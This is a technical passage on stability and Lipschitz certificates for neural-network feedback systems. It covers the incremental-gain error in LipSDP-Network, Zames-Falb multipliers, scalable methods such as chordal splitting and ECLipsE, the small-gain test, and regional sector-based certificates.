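Take two ReLU neurons and two trajectories. From the first trajectory to the second, the input of neuron 1 moves from 0 to 1 and the input of neuron 2 moves from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but the outputs change by 1 and 0. If we apply the inequality that resolved Example B to these changes, we get

(Δw₁ − Δw₂)(Δv₁ − Δv₂ − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)) = 1 × (0 − 1) = −1

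which should not be negative. Within each trajectory the inequality does hold, and its left side is 0 both times.

A neuron whose input moves from v to v + Δv changes its output by Δw = φ(v + Δv) − φ(v). As a function of Δv, this is the activation's curve, shifted so that the starting point lies at the origin. Neuron 1 starts at the ReLU's kink and neuron 2 starts one unit to the left of it, so their shifted curves differ, and the comparison between neurons, which relied on a shared curve, is no longer justified. Each shifted curve still has slopes between 0 and 1, so Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 still holds for each neuron separately.

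For the ReLU, a constraint of the form ΔwᵀQ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 can hold for every pair of trajectories only if Q is diagonal. Suppose neuron 1 is on in both trajectories, neuron 2 is off in both, and every other neuron has the same input in both. Then Δw₁ = Δv₁ and Δw₂ = 0, and the left side reduces to Q₁₂Δv₁Δv₂. Since Δv₁ and Δv₂ can have the same sign or opposite signs, Q₁₂ must be zero. The same argument applies to every other off-diagonal entry of Q.

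The constraints specific to the ReLU also fail for differences. A ReLU's output is never negative, but the change in its output can be, so Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0 is false when one output rises and the other falls. The equality w(w − v) = 0 fails for differences when an input crosses zero. If the input goes from −1 to 1, then Δv = 2 and Δw = 1, so Δw(Δw − Δv) = −1. An input that moves from −a to b changes the output by b/(a + b) times the input change, and this ratio can be anything from 0 to 1. Knowing that the activation is a ReLU therefore adds nothing to the slope restriction.

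The bound of 1.136 for the two-neuron network does not hold for its incremental gain, which is at least 1.698. A suitable input keeps both ReLUs on, and small changes to that input then pass through a linear network with a gain of 1.698.

### The error in LipSDP

This distinction caused an error in a well-known method for bounding the Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method, called LipSDP, in three versions. LipSDP-Layer has one weight per layer and LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron. LipSDP-Network adds a weight for every pair of neurons, which gives the multiplier

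T = Σ λᵢᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ + Σ λᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ, with all λ ≥ 0

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Lemma 1 of the paper asserts that every such T gives a valid constraint on the differences between two evaluations of the network.

The proof starts from a correct result about a single evaluation. If φ(0) = 0 and all neurons share φ, then v and φ(v) satisfy the constraint for every T in the class. The proof then applies this result to the shifted curves φ(vᵢ + δ) − φ(vᵢ). These curves pass through the origin and have slopes within the required bounds, but they generally differ from neuron to neuron, so the result does not apply.

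Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved the lemma with two ReLU inputs, one moving from −1.5 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. The expression that should be non-negative comes to −3. (The paper prints −2, but only the sign matters.) They also gave a network for which the resulting certificate is badly wrong:

f(x) = tanh(1 − x) − tanh(−1 − x) − 0.5

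This function stays within 0.085 of the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. A change in x changes both neurons' inputs by the same amount, Δv. The invalid pair constraint then becomes −(Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≥ 0, which forces the two output changes to be equal. Since f depends only on the difference between the two outputs, the constraint implies that f never changes. LipSDP-Network therefore accepts any positive number, however small, as a Lipschitz bound for f.

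In Example B the same constraint was valid because the two neurons had equal inputs. Here the biases make the inputs differ, and only the changes in the inputs are equal.

The correction is to require T to be diagonal. Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem in this form, and it covers LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues used for their main comparison with other methods. For the cosine network, a weight of 1 on each neuron gives

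(Δw₁ − Δw₂)² − Δv² + 2Δw₁(Δv − Δw₁) + 2Δw₂(Δv − Δw₂) = −(Δv − Δw₁ − Δw₂)²

The right side is never positive, which proves a Lipschitz bound of 1, about 7% above the true value.

Numerical checks could easily have missed the error. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the version with all pairs gave bounds very close to a simple lower estimate, the norm of the product of the weight matrices. For the cosine network that product is zero, so the invalid bound matches the estimate exactly. The sample network on their code page does not expose the error either. All its weights are positive, so the steepest activations are the worst case under either set of constraints, and LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Network both return 36.482. In November 2025 the page still described LipSDP-Network as the most accurate version, without a correction.

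Later research has mostly used the diagonal class. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab used diagonal multipliers the same year in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020), and Gokhale and colleagues still use them in their 2026 conditions for contraction. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) attributes the diagonal class to the original lemma and does not mention the larger class or its refutation.

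Some other activations do allow constraints that link neurons. MaxMin preserves the sum of its two inputs and never increases the distance between two input vectors. Both properties apply to the difference between two trajectories, so an incremental certificate can use them. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends LipSDP to such activations.

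### Why comparisons across time fail

Zames-Falb multipliers relate a neuron's current input and output to its past ones, which requires its activation function to stay the same over time. For the difference between two trajectories, the activation function is shifted by an amount that changes as the trajectories move, so this requirement is not met.

The ReLU counterexample also works with one neuron at two times in place of two neurons. Suppose the two trajectories have the same neuron inputs except at steps k and k − j. At step k the input is 0 in the first trajectory and 1 in the second, and at step k − j it is −1 in the first and 0 in the second. With u = v − w as before, Δw is 1 at step k and zero elsewhere, while Δu is 1 at step k − j and zero elsewhere. The only non-zero term in the Zames-Falb sum for the differences is −hⱼ, so the sum is negative unless hⱼ = 0. Since j can be any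 shift, every weight must be zero, and only the static multiplier remains.

Kulkarni and Safonov proved that Zames-Falb multipliers do not always preserve incremental positivity, which means that a sum that is non-negative for each individual trajectory can be negative for the difference between two. Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025) recount this result and its irony in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*. Zames had argued that a stable system's outputs should not be critically sensitive to small changes in its inputs, but the definition of stability he and Falb used for their multipliers does not require this.

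The switching system in the previous section was a source of slack because a fixed activation cannot switch between curves. Here, however, the ratio Δw/Δv can switch, because an outside input can move both trajectories to another part of the curve at every step.

The loop with the factor α shows this exactly. Add an input d to the neuron's input, take the neuron's output as the output of the loop, and set α = 0.6. Choose d so that the ReLU is on at even steps and off at odd steps. If we change d slightly, the resulting change y in the feedback signal satisfies, at even steps,

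y(k+2) = 0.25 y(k) − 1.152 Δw(k), where Δw(k) = y(k) + Δd(k)

Let Δd alternate between ε and −ε on even steps and be zero on odd steps. The output change then settles into the same pattern with size 12.76ε. To verify this, suppose y is 11.76ε. Then Δw is 12.76ε and the next y is −11.76ε. The incremental gain is therefore at least 12.76, which is also the bound Heath, Das and Carrasco obtain with a static multiplier. A dynamic multiplier lowers the bound on the ordinary gain to 3.76, so the static bound is exact for the incremental gain but at least 3.4 times too high for the ordinary gain.

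Above α = 0.651, the incremental gain is infinite because, under the same on-off pattern, a small difference between two trajectories grows without any further change to the input.

A static incremental bound can still be loose because its storage function is quadratic. In Example C, the larger entry of the difference between two trajectories shrinks by at least the factor r at every step, but the LMI fails once r reaches 0.707. Closing that gap requires a better storage function, because there are no further facts about the ReLU on these two neurons left to use.

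### Which dynamic multipliers are safe

Questions about a limited set of inputs lie between the ordinary gain and the incremental gain. Heath and colleagues worked out which multipliers remain valid for constant and periodic inputs.

A constant input moves the equilibrium and shifts the activation's curve, but the shifted curve does not change with time. Comparisons with the neuron's own past therefore remain valid, and the gain bound also limits deviations from the new steady state. The exception is a multiplier that assumes an odd activation. Tanh is odd, but the shifted curve tanh(v + 1) − tanh(1) is not. For the loop with the factor α, the bounds are:

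| α | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental gain | 12.76 | none | none | none | none |
| Gain around the steady state for any constant input | 3.76 | 5.73 | 10.96 | 121.28 | none |
| Gain from rest, odd activations only | 3.39 | 4.69 | 7.07 | 12.42 | 31.74 |

Heath and colleagues argue that a system can be insensitive to noise without having a finite incremental gain. The second row of the table also bounds the root-mean-square deviation of the output from its steady state, relative to the root-mean-square size of the noise. A controller that holds a fixed setpoint using a noisy sensor can therefore rely on a dynamic multiplier.

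For an input that repeats every T steps, the shifted curve also repeats, so steps can be compared only if they are a multiple of T apart. Altshuller introduced multipliers that use only these comparisons. If such a multiplier exists, the model has a single periodic response to that input, and all trajectories converge to it. At α = 0.7, such multipliers exist for periods of three and five steps but not for any even period. Heath and colleagues show that one can do no better than the static test when covering every period at once.

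They also simulated what can happen without such a guarantee. Their activation was a dead zone, which is zero between −0.2 and 0.2 and has slope 1 outside. Two ReLU neurons with biases can reproduce it. The input repeated the values 1, 0.6, −0.6, −1 and 0. At α = 0.7 the output settled into a five-step cycle, as the multiplier guarantees. At α = 0.9 it had not settled after a million steps, and nearby trajectories separated at an average rate of about 1.2% per step, which indicates chaos. The gain bound of 12.42 still holds, because it limits only the size of the output.

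For a continuous-time loop by Fromion and Safonov, a Zames-Falb multiplier proves that the gain is finite at a gain setting of 909. But when a sine wave drives the loop at that setting, the loop has two different periodic responses, and the starting state determines which one occurs. The static test guarantees incremental stability only up to a setting of 20.77.

Another option is to restrict the linear part of the model. Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2025), in *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems*, prove incremental stability for loops whose linear part maps non-negative inputs to non-negative outputs. *Incremental Peak-to-Peak Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-Time Positive Luré Systems* (2025) bounds the largest output difference relative to the largest input difference for positive systems. It uses linear programming and avoids Zames-Falb multipliers,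 which can produce invalid certificates in this setting.

### Example A with an input

Example A was the stable loop that every slope-based certificate rejects. Add an input u:

x⁺ = −0.5x − 1.3 ReLU(x) + u

At a constant u = 2.8, the state x = 1 is an equilibrium, because −0.5 − 1.3 + 2.8 = 1. The ReLU is on there, so the model has slope −1.8 and a small deviation grows by 80% at every step:

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
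|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trajectory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second trajectory | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.34 | 2.10 | 3.29 |

The second trajectory ends up alternating between 14 and −22.4, as does every trajectory that does not start exactly at 1. A single input change of 0.01 can move the model from one behaviour to the other, so the incremental gain is infinite.

The ordinary gain is still finite. Let N(x) be 1.9x for positive x and |x| for negative x. Without an input, N(x) shrinks by at least 5% per step, and an input u adds at most 1.9|u| to it. Summing over time, as for the tank loop, gives a gain of at most 1.9/0.05 = 38.

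At zero input, slope-based certificates failed because they were needlessly strict: the ReLU never acts like the line φ(v) = v twice in a row. At u = 2.8, it acts like that line for as long as the state stays near 1, so no valid certificate could bound the incremental gain. Whether the failure counts as conservatism therefore depends on the property one wants to prove.

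## Slack added to make certificates work for large networks

The LMI for a network in a feedback loop has a row and a column for every neuron, plus a few for the plant and the disturbance. A network with 60 layers of 50 neurons therefore gives a matrix with slightly more than 3,000 rows. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) reports that the computation needed to get a Lipschitz bound from such an LMI grows as the fourth power of the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons take about 10,000 times as long. Analysts who run out of time or memory have to simplify the problem, and many simplifications raise the bound.

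### What size costs

Fazlyab and colleagues timed their LipSDP method on networks with one hidden layer:

| Neurons | One weight per neuron | One weight for the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 1,000 | 28 s | 18 s |
| 2,000 | 201 s | 146 s |
| 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |

With 3,000 neurons, using one weight instead of 3,000 saves only about a third of the time because the matrix stays the same size. In this problem, the matrix's size affects the time more than the number of weights does.

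A solver can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons to predict the motion of a cart that balances a pole. Predicting three steps ahead means applying the network three times, which gives an LMI with 484 rows. On this problem, the solver sometimes exhausted the server's 692 GB of memory.

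The likely reason is the way the software passed the problem to the solver. A symmetric matrix with 484 rows has 117,370 independent entries. If each entry becomes an equation, the solver may need a table with 117,370 rows and columns, which takes about 110 GB of memory before the solver makes any copies. Xue and colleagues found that passing the dual of the same problem often made the solver more than ten times faster. The size of the largest network an analyst can certify therefore depends partly on the software.

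The computational burden is even greater during training, when the LMI must be solved repeatedly as the network changes. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this problem for observers, which estimate a system's hidden state from measurements. Small networks often fail to capture fast-changing uncertainties, while large ones make repeatedly solving the LMI too computationally demanding.

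### Savings that keep the bound

In a feedforward network, each layer exchanges signals only with its neighbours, so most entries of the matrix are zero. With three layers of one neuron each, it looks like this:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | a | b | 0 |
| Layer 2 | b | c | f |
| Layer 3 | 0 | f | g |

If the matrix has to be negative definite, we can split its middle entry into c = c₁ + c₂ and instead require two smaller matrices to be negative definite, one with entries a, b and c₁ and the other with entries c₂, f and g. The large matrix is then also negative definite, because it is the sum of the two smaller ones padded with zeros.

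Conversely, if the large matrix is negative definite, we can split it into two small matrices that are also negative definite. The first is negative definite when a < 0 and c₁ < b²/a, so we choose c₁ just below b²/a. This leaves slightly more than c − b²/a for the second matrix, where c − b²/a is the middle entry of the large matrix after eliminating layer 1. Because the inequality for the large matrix is strict, the second matrix is still negative definite if the difference is small enough.

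The same kind of split works for any matrix with chordal sparsity. If lines join every two neurons that share a non-zero entry, the pattern is chordal when every closed path through four or more neurons has an extra line between two neurons that are not neighbors on the path. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that LipSDP's matrix can be split in this way without changing the bound. For 100 layers of 50 neurons, about 100 matrices with 100 rows each replace one matrix with 5,000 rows. They also added comparisons between nearby neurons and found that the bounds fell by at least a factor of ten. But these comparisons fail for differences between trajectories, and the researchers later added a footnote stating that, in general, only the version without them certifies the Lipschitz constant.

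A feedback loop breaks the pattern because the plant connects the last layer back to the first, creating a long closed path without shortcuts. In their work on the cart model, Xue and colleagues faced the same difficulty with properties that relate a network's input to its output. They treated the last layer as if it shared entries with every other layer. Each small matrix then covers two adjacent layers and the last one, or about 150 rows for layers of 50 neurons, and the bound does not change. They also split these matrices a second time. They proved that the result is still a valid certificate, but only conjectured that the second split does not loosen the bound.

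Splitting mainly helps with deep networks. In the Lipschitz experiments, it was much faster for networks with more than 20 layers, but not always for those with ten or fewer, probably because the solver also has to make the pieces add up to the original matrix. Splitting by layers does not divide a wide layer, and a recurrent network with a single densely connected layer has no zeros to exploit.

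Another approach keeps the same optimum but changes the solver. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (2024) turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem that first-order methods can solve with much less memory. These methods approach the optimum gradually, so the bound depends on how close they get. On random networks with 50 layers, Xu and Sivaranjani obtained bounds up to a million times larger than the product of the layers' norms, which is the simplest Lipschitz bound. In the feedback loops described below, the same algorithm gave the best results of the Lipschitz methods tested wherever it had enough memory.

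### Savings that loosen the bound

Using one weight per layer is the simplest way to trade accuracy for speed. Another way is to cut the network into pieces, bound each piece separately and multiply the bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues used five-layer pieces to bound a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes. The product is a valid bound, but it is loose unless each piece outputs the signal that the next piece amplifies most.

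ECLipsE avoids the product by eliminating one layer at a time, as in the three-neuron example. Write Wᵢ for the weights of layer i and Λᵢ for its diagonal multiplier. Starting from M₀ = I, the method computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ

and every Mᵢ has to be positive definite. The last one determines the Lipschitz bound. This recursion is equivalent to the full LipSDP condition, so it adds no slack by itself. The slack comes from choosing each Λᵢ by looking only one layer ahead, when a different choice might have led to a better bound at the end. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one weight per layer and computes it from a formula, without a solver.

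For n layers of m neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani report that computation scales as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. At 100 layers, ECLipsE therefore reduces computation by a factor of about a million compared with LipSDP. With 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP with one weight per neuron failed to finish within 15 minutes at 30 layers. ECLipsE-Fast computed a bound for a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in under 16 seconds, while ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the layers had 300 neurons. Where all the methods finished, the ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast bounds were close to LipSDP's. In *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Syed and Hu (2025) developed more accurate formulas for the weights, but still see a need for research on the trade-off between scale and tightness.

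### The small-gain test

A Lipschitz bound describes the network alone. The small-gain test turns it into a statement about the whole loop.

Let v be the signal that enters the network and w the one that leaves it. Take two trajectories that start from the same state, and write Δ for the difference between them. If L is a Lipschitz bound for the network, then

‖Δw‖ ≤ L‖Δv‖

Let g be the plant's gain from w to v, and h its gain from the disturbance d to v. Then

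‖Δv‖ ≤ g‖Δw‖ + h‖Δd‖ ≤ gL‖Δv‖ + h‖Δd‖

If gL < 1, we can move the term gL‖Δv‖ to the left and divide, which gives

‖Δv‖ ≤ h/(1 − gL) · ‖Δd‖

The norms are taken over the steps up to some time T, so they are finite, and the result holds for every T. The loop therefore has a finite incremental gain if the product of the gains around it is below one. The test uses only L to describe the network, so once L is known, it takes the same amount of computation for a thousand layers as for two.

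The price is that L says nothing about the direction or sign of the network's output. Consider this model:

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ − 0.8 tanh(x₁)

x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + 0.8 tanh(x₁)

The system is stable. In the first line, x₁⁺ always lies between −0.3x₁ and 0.5x₁. The second line passes a signal from x₁ to x₂, but x₂ has no effect on x₁.

For the small-gain test, the network maps the state (x₁, x₂) to the two tanh terms and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.8√2, or about 1.13. The plant x⁺ = 0.5x + w has a gain of 2, so the product is 2.26 and the test fails. It has to fail because other networks with the same or a smaller Lipschitz constant make the loop unstable. One replaces −0.8 tanh(x₁) in the first line with +0.8x₁, which has the wrong sign. Another replaces 0.8 tanh(x₁) in the second line with 0.8x₂, which depends on the wrong state. In both cases, one state grows by 30% per step.

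The full LMI uses both facts and succeeds. With w = tanh(x₁), V = 10x₁² + x₂² and a multiplier of 4, its expression is

−7.5x₁² − 0.96w² + 0.8wx₂ − 0.75x₂²

which is negative whenever x₁, x₂ and w are not all zero.

### Keeping part of the connection between plant and network

In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) recover much of this information without returning to the full LMI. They divide the LMI at the boundary between the plant and the network. Let ξ contain all the signals that the network's input may depend on, such as the plant's state and the disturbance. They look for matrices Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ such that the network always satisfies

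ΔξᵀY₁Δξ + 2ΔξᵀY₃Δw + ΔwᵀY₂Δw ≤ 0

and such that this one inequality is all the plant's LMI needs to know about the network.

If the solver can choose all three matrices and every layer's multiplier together, the divided problem is equivalent to the full LMI. The small-gain test is the special case Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L² and Y₃ = 0, which reduces the inequality to |Δw| ≤ L|Δξ|. A general Y₁ can weight the directions of ξ differently, and the Y₃ term contains products of inputs and outputs, so it depends on their signs. The sector inequality w(x₁ − w) ≥ 0 in the two-state example has this more general form.

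Finding the best matrices would still involve every layer at once, so Wang and colleagues alternate between parts of the problem. They first use a fast Lipschitz method to choose the multipliers for all layers except the last. Eliminating those layers leaves LMIs whose size depends only on the plant and the last two layers. They solve these for Y₂, Y₃ and the last multiplier, then improve Y₁ and start the next round, running at most ten rounds.

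Any certificate found this way is also a solution of the full LMI. The bound can be worse than the best one the full LMI allows, because the Lipschitz method sets the earlier multipliers without accounting for the rest of the loop. If the search fails, the result is inconclusive, since the full LMI might still have a solution. With layers of 50 neurons, the largest matrix in the reduced problem has slightly more than 100 rows regardless of the number of layers, while the full LMI for 5,000 layers would have more than 250,000.

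Wang and colleagues tested the method on two artificial plants. The first has a single state:

x⁺ = −0.5x + (w₁ + … + w₅₀) + 0.5q + 0.4d

The network takes x as input, and q comes from an uncertain component that represents effects missing from the model. The analyst knows only that this component satisfies two quadratic constraints, so the bound must hold for every component that satisfies them. The second plant has the same uncertain component and five states, all of which the network takes as input. The sum of the network's outputs enters each state equally.

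They ran the tests on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and searched for the smallest certifiable incremental gain in steps of 0.01. The ranges in the table cover six Lipschitz methods, apart from those that failed at 5,000 layers:

| Plant and test | 20 layers | 60 layers | 80 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, full LMI | 6.48 | 6.41 | out of memory | out of memory |
| One state, new method | 6.51–8.60 | 6.46–7.71 | 6.49–8.41 | 6.92–8.52 |
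| One state, small-gain | 7.40–10.75 | 7.14–9.16 | 7.28–10.40 | 7.61–10.61 |
| Five states, full LMI | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Five states, new method | 7.91–9.23 | 7.75–9.21 | 7.73–8.98 | 7.72–8.91 |
| Five states, small-gain | 9.82–11.60 | 9.20–11.57 | 9.35–11.53 | 10.29–11.48 |

The chordal version of the full LMI gave the same bounds and also ran out of memory at 80 layers, so the exact split did not extend the range of depths on this laptop.

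At 20 layers, the small-gain test with the best Lipschitz method is 14% above the full LMI for the first plant and 27% above it for the second. Roughly this much slack comes from reducing the network to one number. The least accurate Lipschitz method adds another 45% for the first plant and 18% for the second, so the larger source of slack depends on the plant. The new method at its best is only 0.5% and 2% above the full LMI, but it also depends on the Lipschitz method. For the first plant, its worst result of 8.60 is higher than the best small-gain result of 7.40.

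At 5,000 layers, the eigenvalue method ran out of memory and ECLipsE took more than an hour. Only the methods with explicit formulas remained, and there was no full LMI result to compare them with. The new method ran about as fast as the small-gain test, but the reported times cover a single check at the final bound and exclude the search for that bound.

The third test is closer to an engineering problem. A 12 kg spacecraft approaches another in orbit, steered by a linear controller with a correction from a tanh network. The network has two layers of 256 neurons and two outputs, and each thruster's force may be off by up to 5%. The full LMI bounds the incremental gain from a thrust disturbance to the spacecraft's position and velocity at 1.15. The best bound from the new method is 1.23, and the best from the small-gain test is 1.79, which is 56% above the full LMI. With only 514 neurons,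 the full LMI still fits on the laptop, so an engineer would not need either shortcut here.

All of these numbers are upper bounds. The full LMI is the least conservative of the tests compared, but it still uses diagonal static multipliers and a quadratic storage function, the combination that failed on Example C. The small gap between 6.51 and 6.48 shows how closely Wang and colleagues' method reproduces the full LMI. They report no lower bounds, so the distance from either number to the true gain is unknown. If the true incremental gain of that loop were 4, for example, both bounds would be more than 60% too high.

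## Tighter bounds on a limited operating region

The certificates so far cover every state. Some models do not return to equilibrium from every state, so no such certificate can exist for them. For example, the tank whose deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step without control recovers only from deviations below about 1.9. But an engineer may only need to know that it recovers from a deviation of 1. On a limited range like this, the activations satisfy tighter inequalities than the sector [0, 1], and a proof can use them.

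### Narrower sectors on a known range

The curve of tanh bends away from the line φ(v) = v as the input grows. If |v| is at most v̄, the ratio tanh(v)/v is smallest at the ends of the range, so the graph lies in the sector [tanh(v̄)/v̄, 1]. The slope is also smallest at the ends, where it is 1 − tanh²(v̄):

| Input range | Sector | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | [0.924, 1] | [0.786, 1] |
| −1 to 1 | [0.762, 1] | [0.420, 1] |
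| −2 to 2 | [0.482, 1] | [0.071, 1] |
| −3 to 3 | [0.332, 1] | [0.010, 1] |
| unlimited | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

For inputs between −1 and 1, the sector is less than a quarter as wide as the global one. The slope interval widens faster as the range grows, so an incremental bound, which depends on slopes, benefits less from restricting the range. However, the range is one of the few facts about an activation that can still be used to analyze the difference between two trajectories, provided both stay inside it.

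When biases move the equilibrium away from zero, Yin and colleagues centre the sector on the neuron's equilibrium point. For example, a tanh neuron whose input rests at 1 and stays between 0 and 2 has the sector [0.20, 0.76] around that point, which excludes slopes of both 0 and 1.

Limiting the input range does not tighten the sector of a ReLU that rests at zero, because the ReLU's graph looks the same at every scale. It does tighten the sector of a ReLU that rests elsewhere. By the formula that Pauli and colleagues give, a ReLU resting at an input of 1 has the sector [0.5, 1] if its input moves by at most 2. If the input moves by at most 1, it never crosses the kink, and the ReLU is exactly linear.

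### From one layer to the next

The state directly determines only the inputs of the first layer. Yin and colleagues choose a range for these inputs and compute the other ranges from it. The activation turns each input range into an output range. For a neuron in the next layer, the centre of the input range is the weighted sum of the centres of the previous layer's output ranges, plus the bias. Its half-width is the sum of those ranges' half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of the corresponding weight.

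In the tank loop, suppose that |x| ≤ 1. The first neuron's input 2x lies between −2 and 2, so its sector is [0.482, 1] and its output lies between −0.964 and 0.964. That output is the second neuron's input, so the second neuron's sector is [0.774, 1]. The lower ends of the two sectors multiply to 0.373, so the controller's correction is between 0.373 and 1 times the deviation. With the growth factor of 1.2, the next state is x⁺ = ax for some a between 0.2 and 0.827, so the deviation shrinks by at least 17%.

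Interval arithmetic can overestimate the ranges because it treats the outputs of a layer as independent. In Example B, two ReLUs receive the same x and cancel, so their difference is always 0. For |x| ≤ 1, each output can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives the difference a range of −1 to 1.

CROWN bounds each neuron between two lines, which keeps part of the connection between the neurons. Here the ReLU lies between the lines x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Using the upper line for one neuron and the lower line for the other bounds their difference by (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 0.5. This is half the interval bound, but the true difference is zero.

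### Why the region must be invariant

The narrow sector is valid only while the state stays in the region, and the proof that the state stays there relies on the narrow sector. This circularity is harmless with a single state variable, because x cannot leave the region if |x| shrinks at every step. The argument can fail when there are more state variables.

Suppose the tank's heating element holds residual heat h, which flows into the tank and halves at every step:

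x⁺ = 1.2x + h − 0.5 tanh(tanh(2x)) and h⁺ = 0.5h

For |x| ≤ 1, the first equation is x⁺ = ax + h with a between 0.2 and 0.827. Take V = x² + 5h². At the largest a, V changes by about −0.32x² + 1.65xh − 2.75h², which is negative for every non-zero state, and smaller values of a only help. So V falls from every state with |x| ≤ 1. Yet from x = 1 and h = 2 the tank runs away:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
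|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2.83 | 4.01 | 4.93 |
| h | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| V | 21 | 13.0 | 17.3 | 24.6 |

V falls at the first step, as the certificate guarantees. But that step moves x out of the range where the narrow sector bound holds, and V then rises.

The remedy is to claim stability only for a sublevel set of V, the set of states where V is at most some number ρ, with ρ chosen so that the set fits inside the assumed range. Here x² + 5h² ≤ 1 implies |x| ≤ 1. If the state is in this set at step k, the narrow sector holds at that step, so V decreases and the state is still in the set at step k + 1. By induction, the sector holds at every later step and the state goes to zero. The set is therefore invariant, meaning that trajectories cannot leave it, and it lies inside the region of attraction.

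Yin and colleagues make the same argument for networks of any depth. Let the set be xᵀPx ≤ 1 and let W be the row of weights into one first-layer neuron. The largest value of Wx on the set is the square root of WP⁻¹Wᵀ, so Wx stays within the assumed range v̄ if WP⁻¹Wᵀ ≤ v̄². One can write this condition as an LMI in P and add it to the stability LMI, once for each first-layer neuron. The later layers need no such condition because their ranges follow from those of the first layer. To make the set large, the solver minimizes the trace of P.

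Because trajectories must stay where the sector bound holds, the certified set of starting states can be much smaller than that region. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami, 2025) builds a sector for a whole network layer by layer, much as we did for the tank, and applies it to positive systems. In its two-state example, the controller stays in a safe sector while the sum of the two states is at most 12.2. That sum can rise before a trajectory settles, so convergence is guaranteed only from starting sums up to 5.12.

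A regional gain bound also needs a maximum disturbance size, and the proof must show that no disturbance up to that size can push the state out of the set. In the tank without residual heat, for example, a constant disturbance of 0.23 is enough to drive the temperature away permanently, so no finite gain holds for all disturbances.

### How large a region to assume

A small assumed range gives narrow sectors, but the certified set has to fit inside it. A large range leaves more room but makes the sectors wide. In the tank with residual heat, let |x| ≤ r be the assumed range, and for each r take the best certificate of the form V = x² + ch²:

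| Assumed limit r | Largest factor a | Certified area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.53 |
| 1.45 | 0.94 | 1.98 |
| 1.8 | 0.99 | 1.33 |
| 1.9 | 0.9997 | 0.24 |
| 2.0 | 1.01 | no certificate |

At r = 1.9 the sector is so wide that V barely falls, and the certified region is very thin. Even the best choice in the table leaves out safe states. For example, at x = 0 its certified region only covers residual heat up to h = 0.43, although the tank also recovers from h = 1.

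Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of ranges and keeping the one with the largest certified set. Pauli and colleagues first find the largest range for which the LMI has a solution, then search smaller ranges for the best set. For a car's steering controller with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, static constraints gave a certificate for ranges up to 0.67. Adding simple Zames-Falb multipliers raised this limit to 1.47 and enlarged the certified set, but increased the solve time from 0.9 to 124 seconds.

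### Regional certificates for recurrent networks

Some common control designs rule out a global certificate. Controllers often include an integrator, which adds up the tracking error over time to remove any lasting offset. The sector [0, 1] allows every activation to output zero, and then the integrator's value never decays. La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* that the global LMI therefore has no solution for any controller gains.

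The first of their two regional conditions narrows the sector to [h/(1 + h), 1] for a chosen h. With h = 1 the sector is [0.5, 1], which is valid for tanh when |v| ≤ 1.92. They start from a value of h for which the LMI has a solution, raise it in steps and keep the largest certified set. They also prove that this method works on some range exactly when the model's linearization at the equilibrium is stable. For models that meet this condition, conservatism can make the certified region small but cannot prevent a proof.

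The second condition splits tanh into a function that saturates at ±1 and a remainder in the sector [0, 0.238]. The saturating function satisfies an inequality whose region the solver can choose together with P, so no search over h is needed.

La Bella and colleagues tried both the split and sector narrowing on a model of a chemical process that neutralizes acidity, fitted to 30,000 samples. With three network states, the split gave the larger region. With more than three, the split ran into numerical problems, while sector narrowing found a solution in every test, with up to 50 states.

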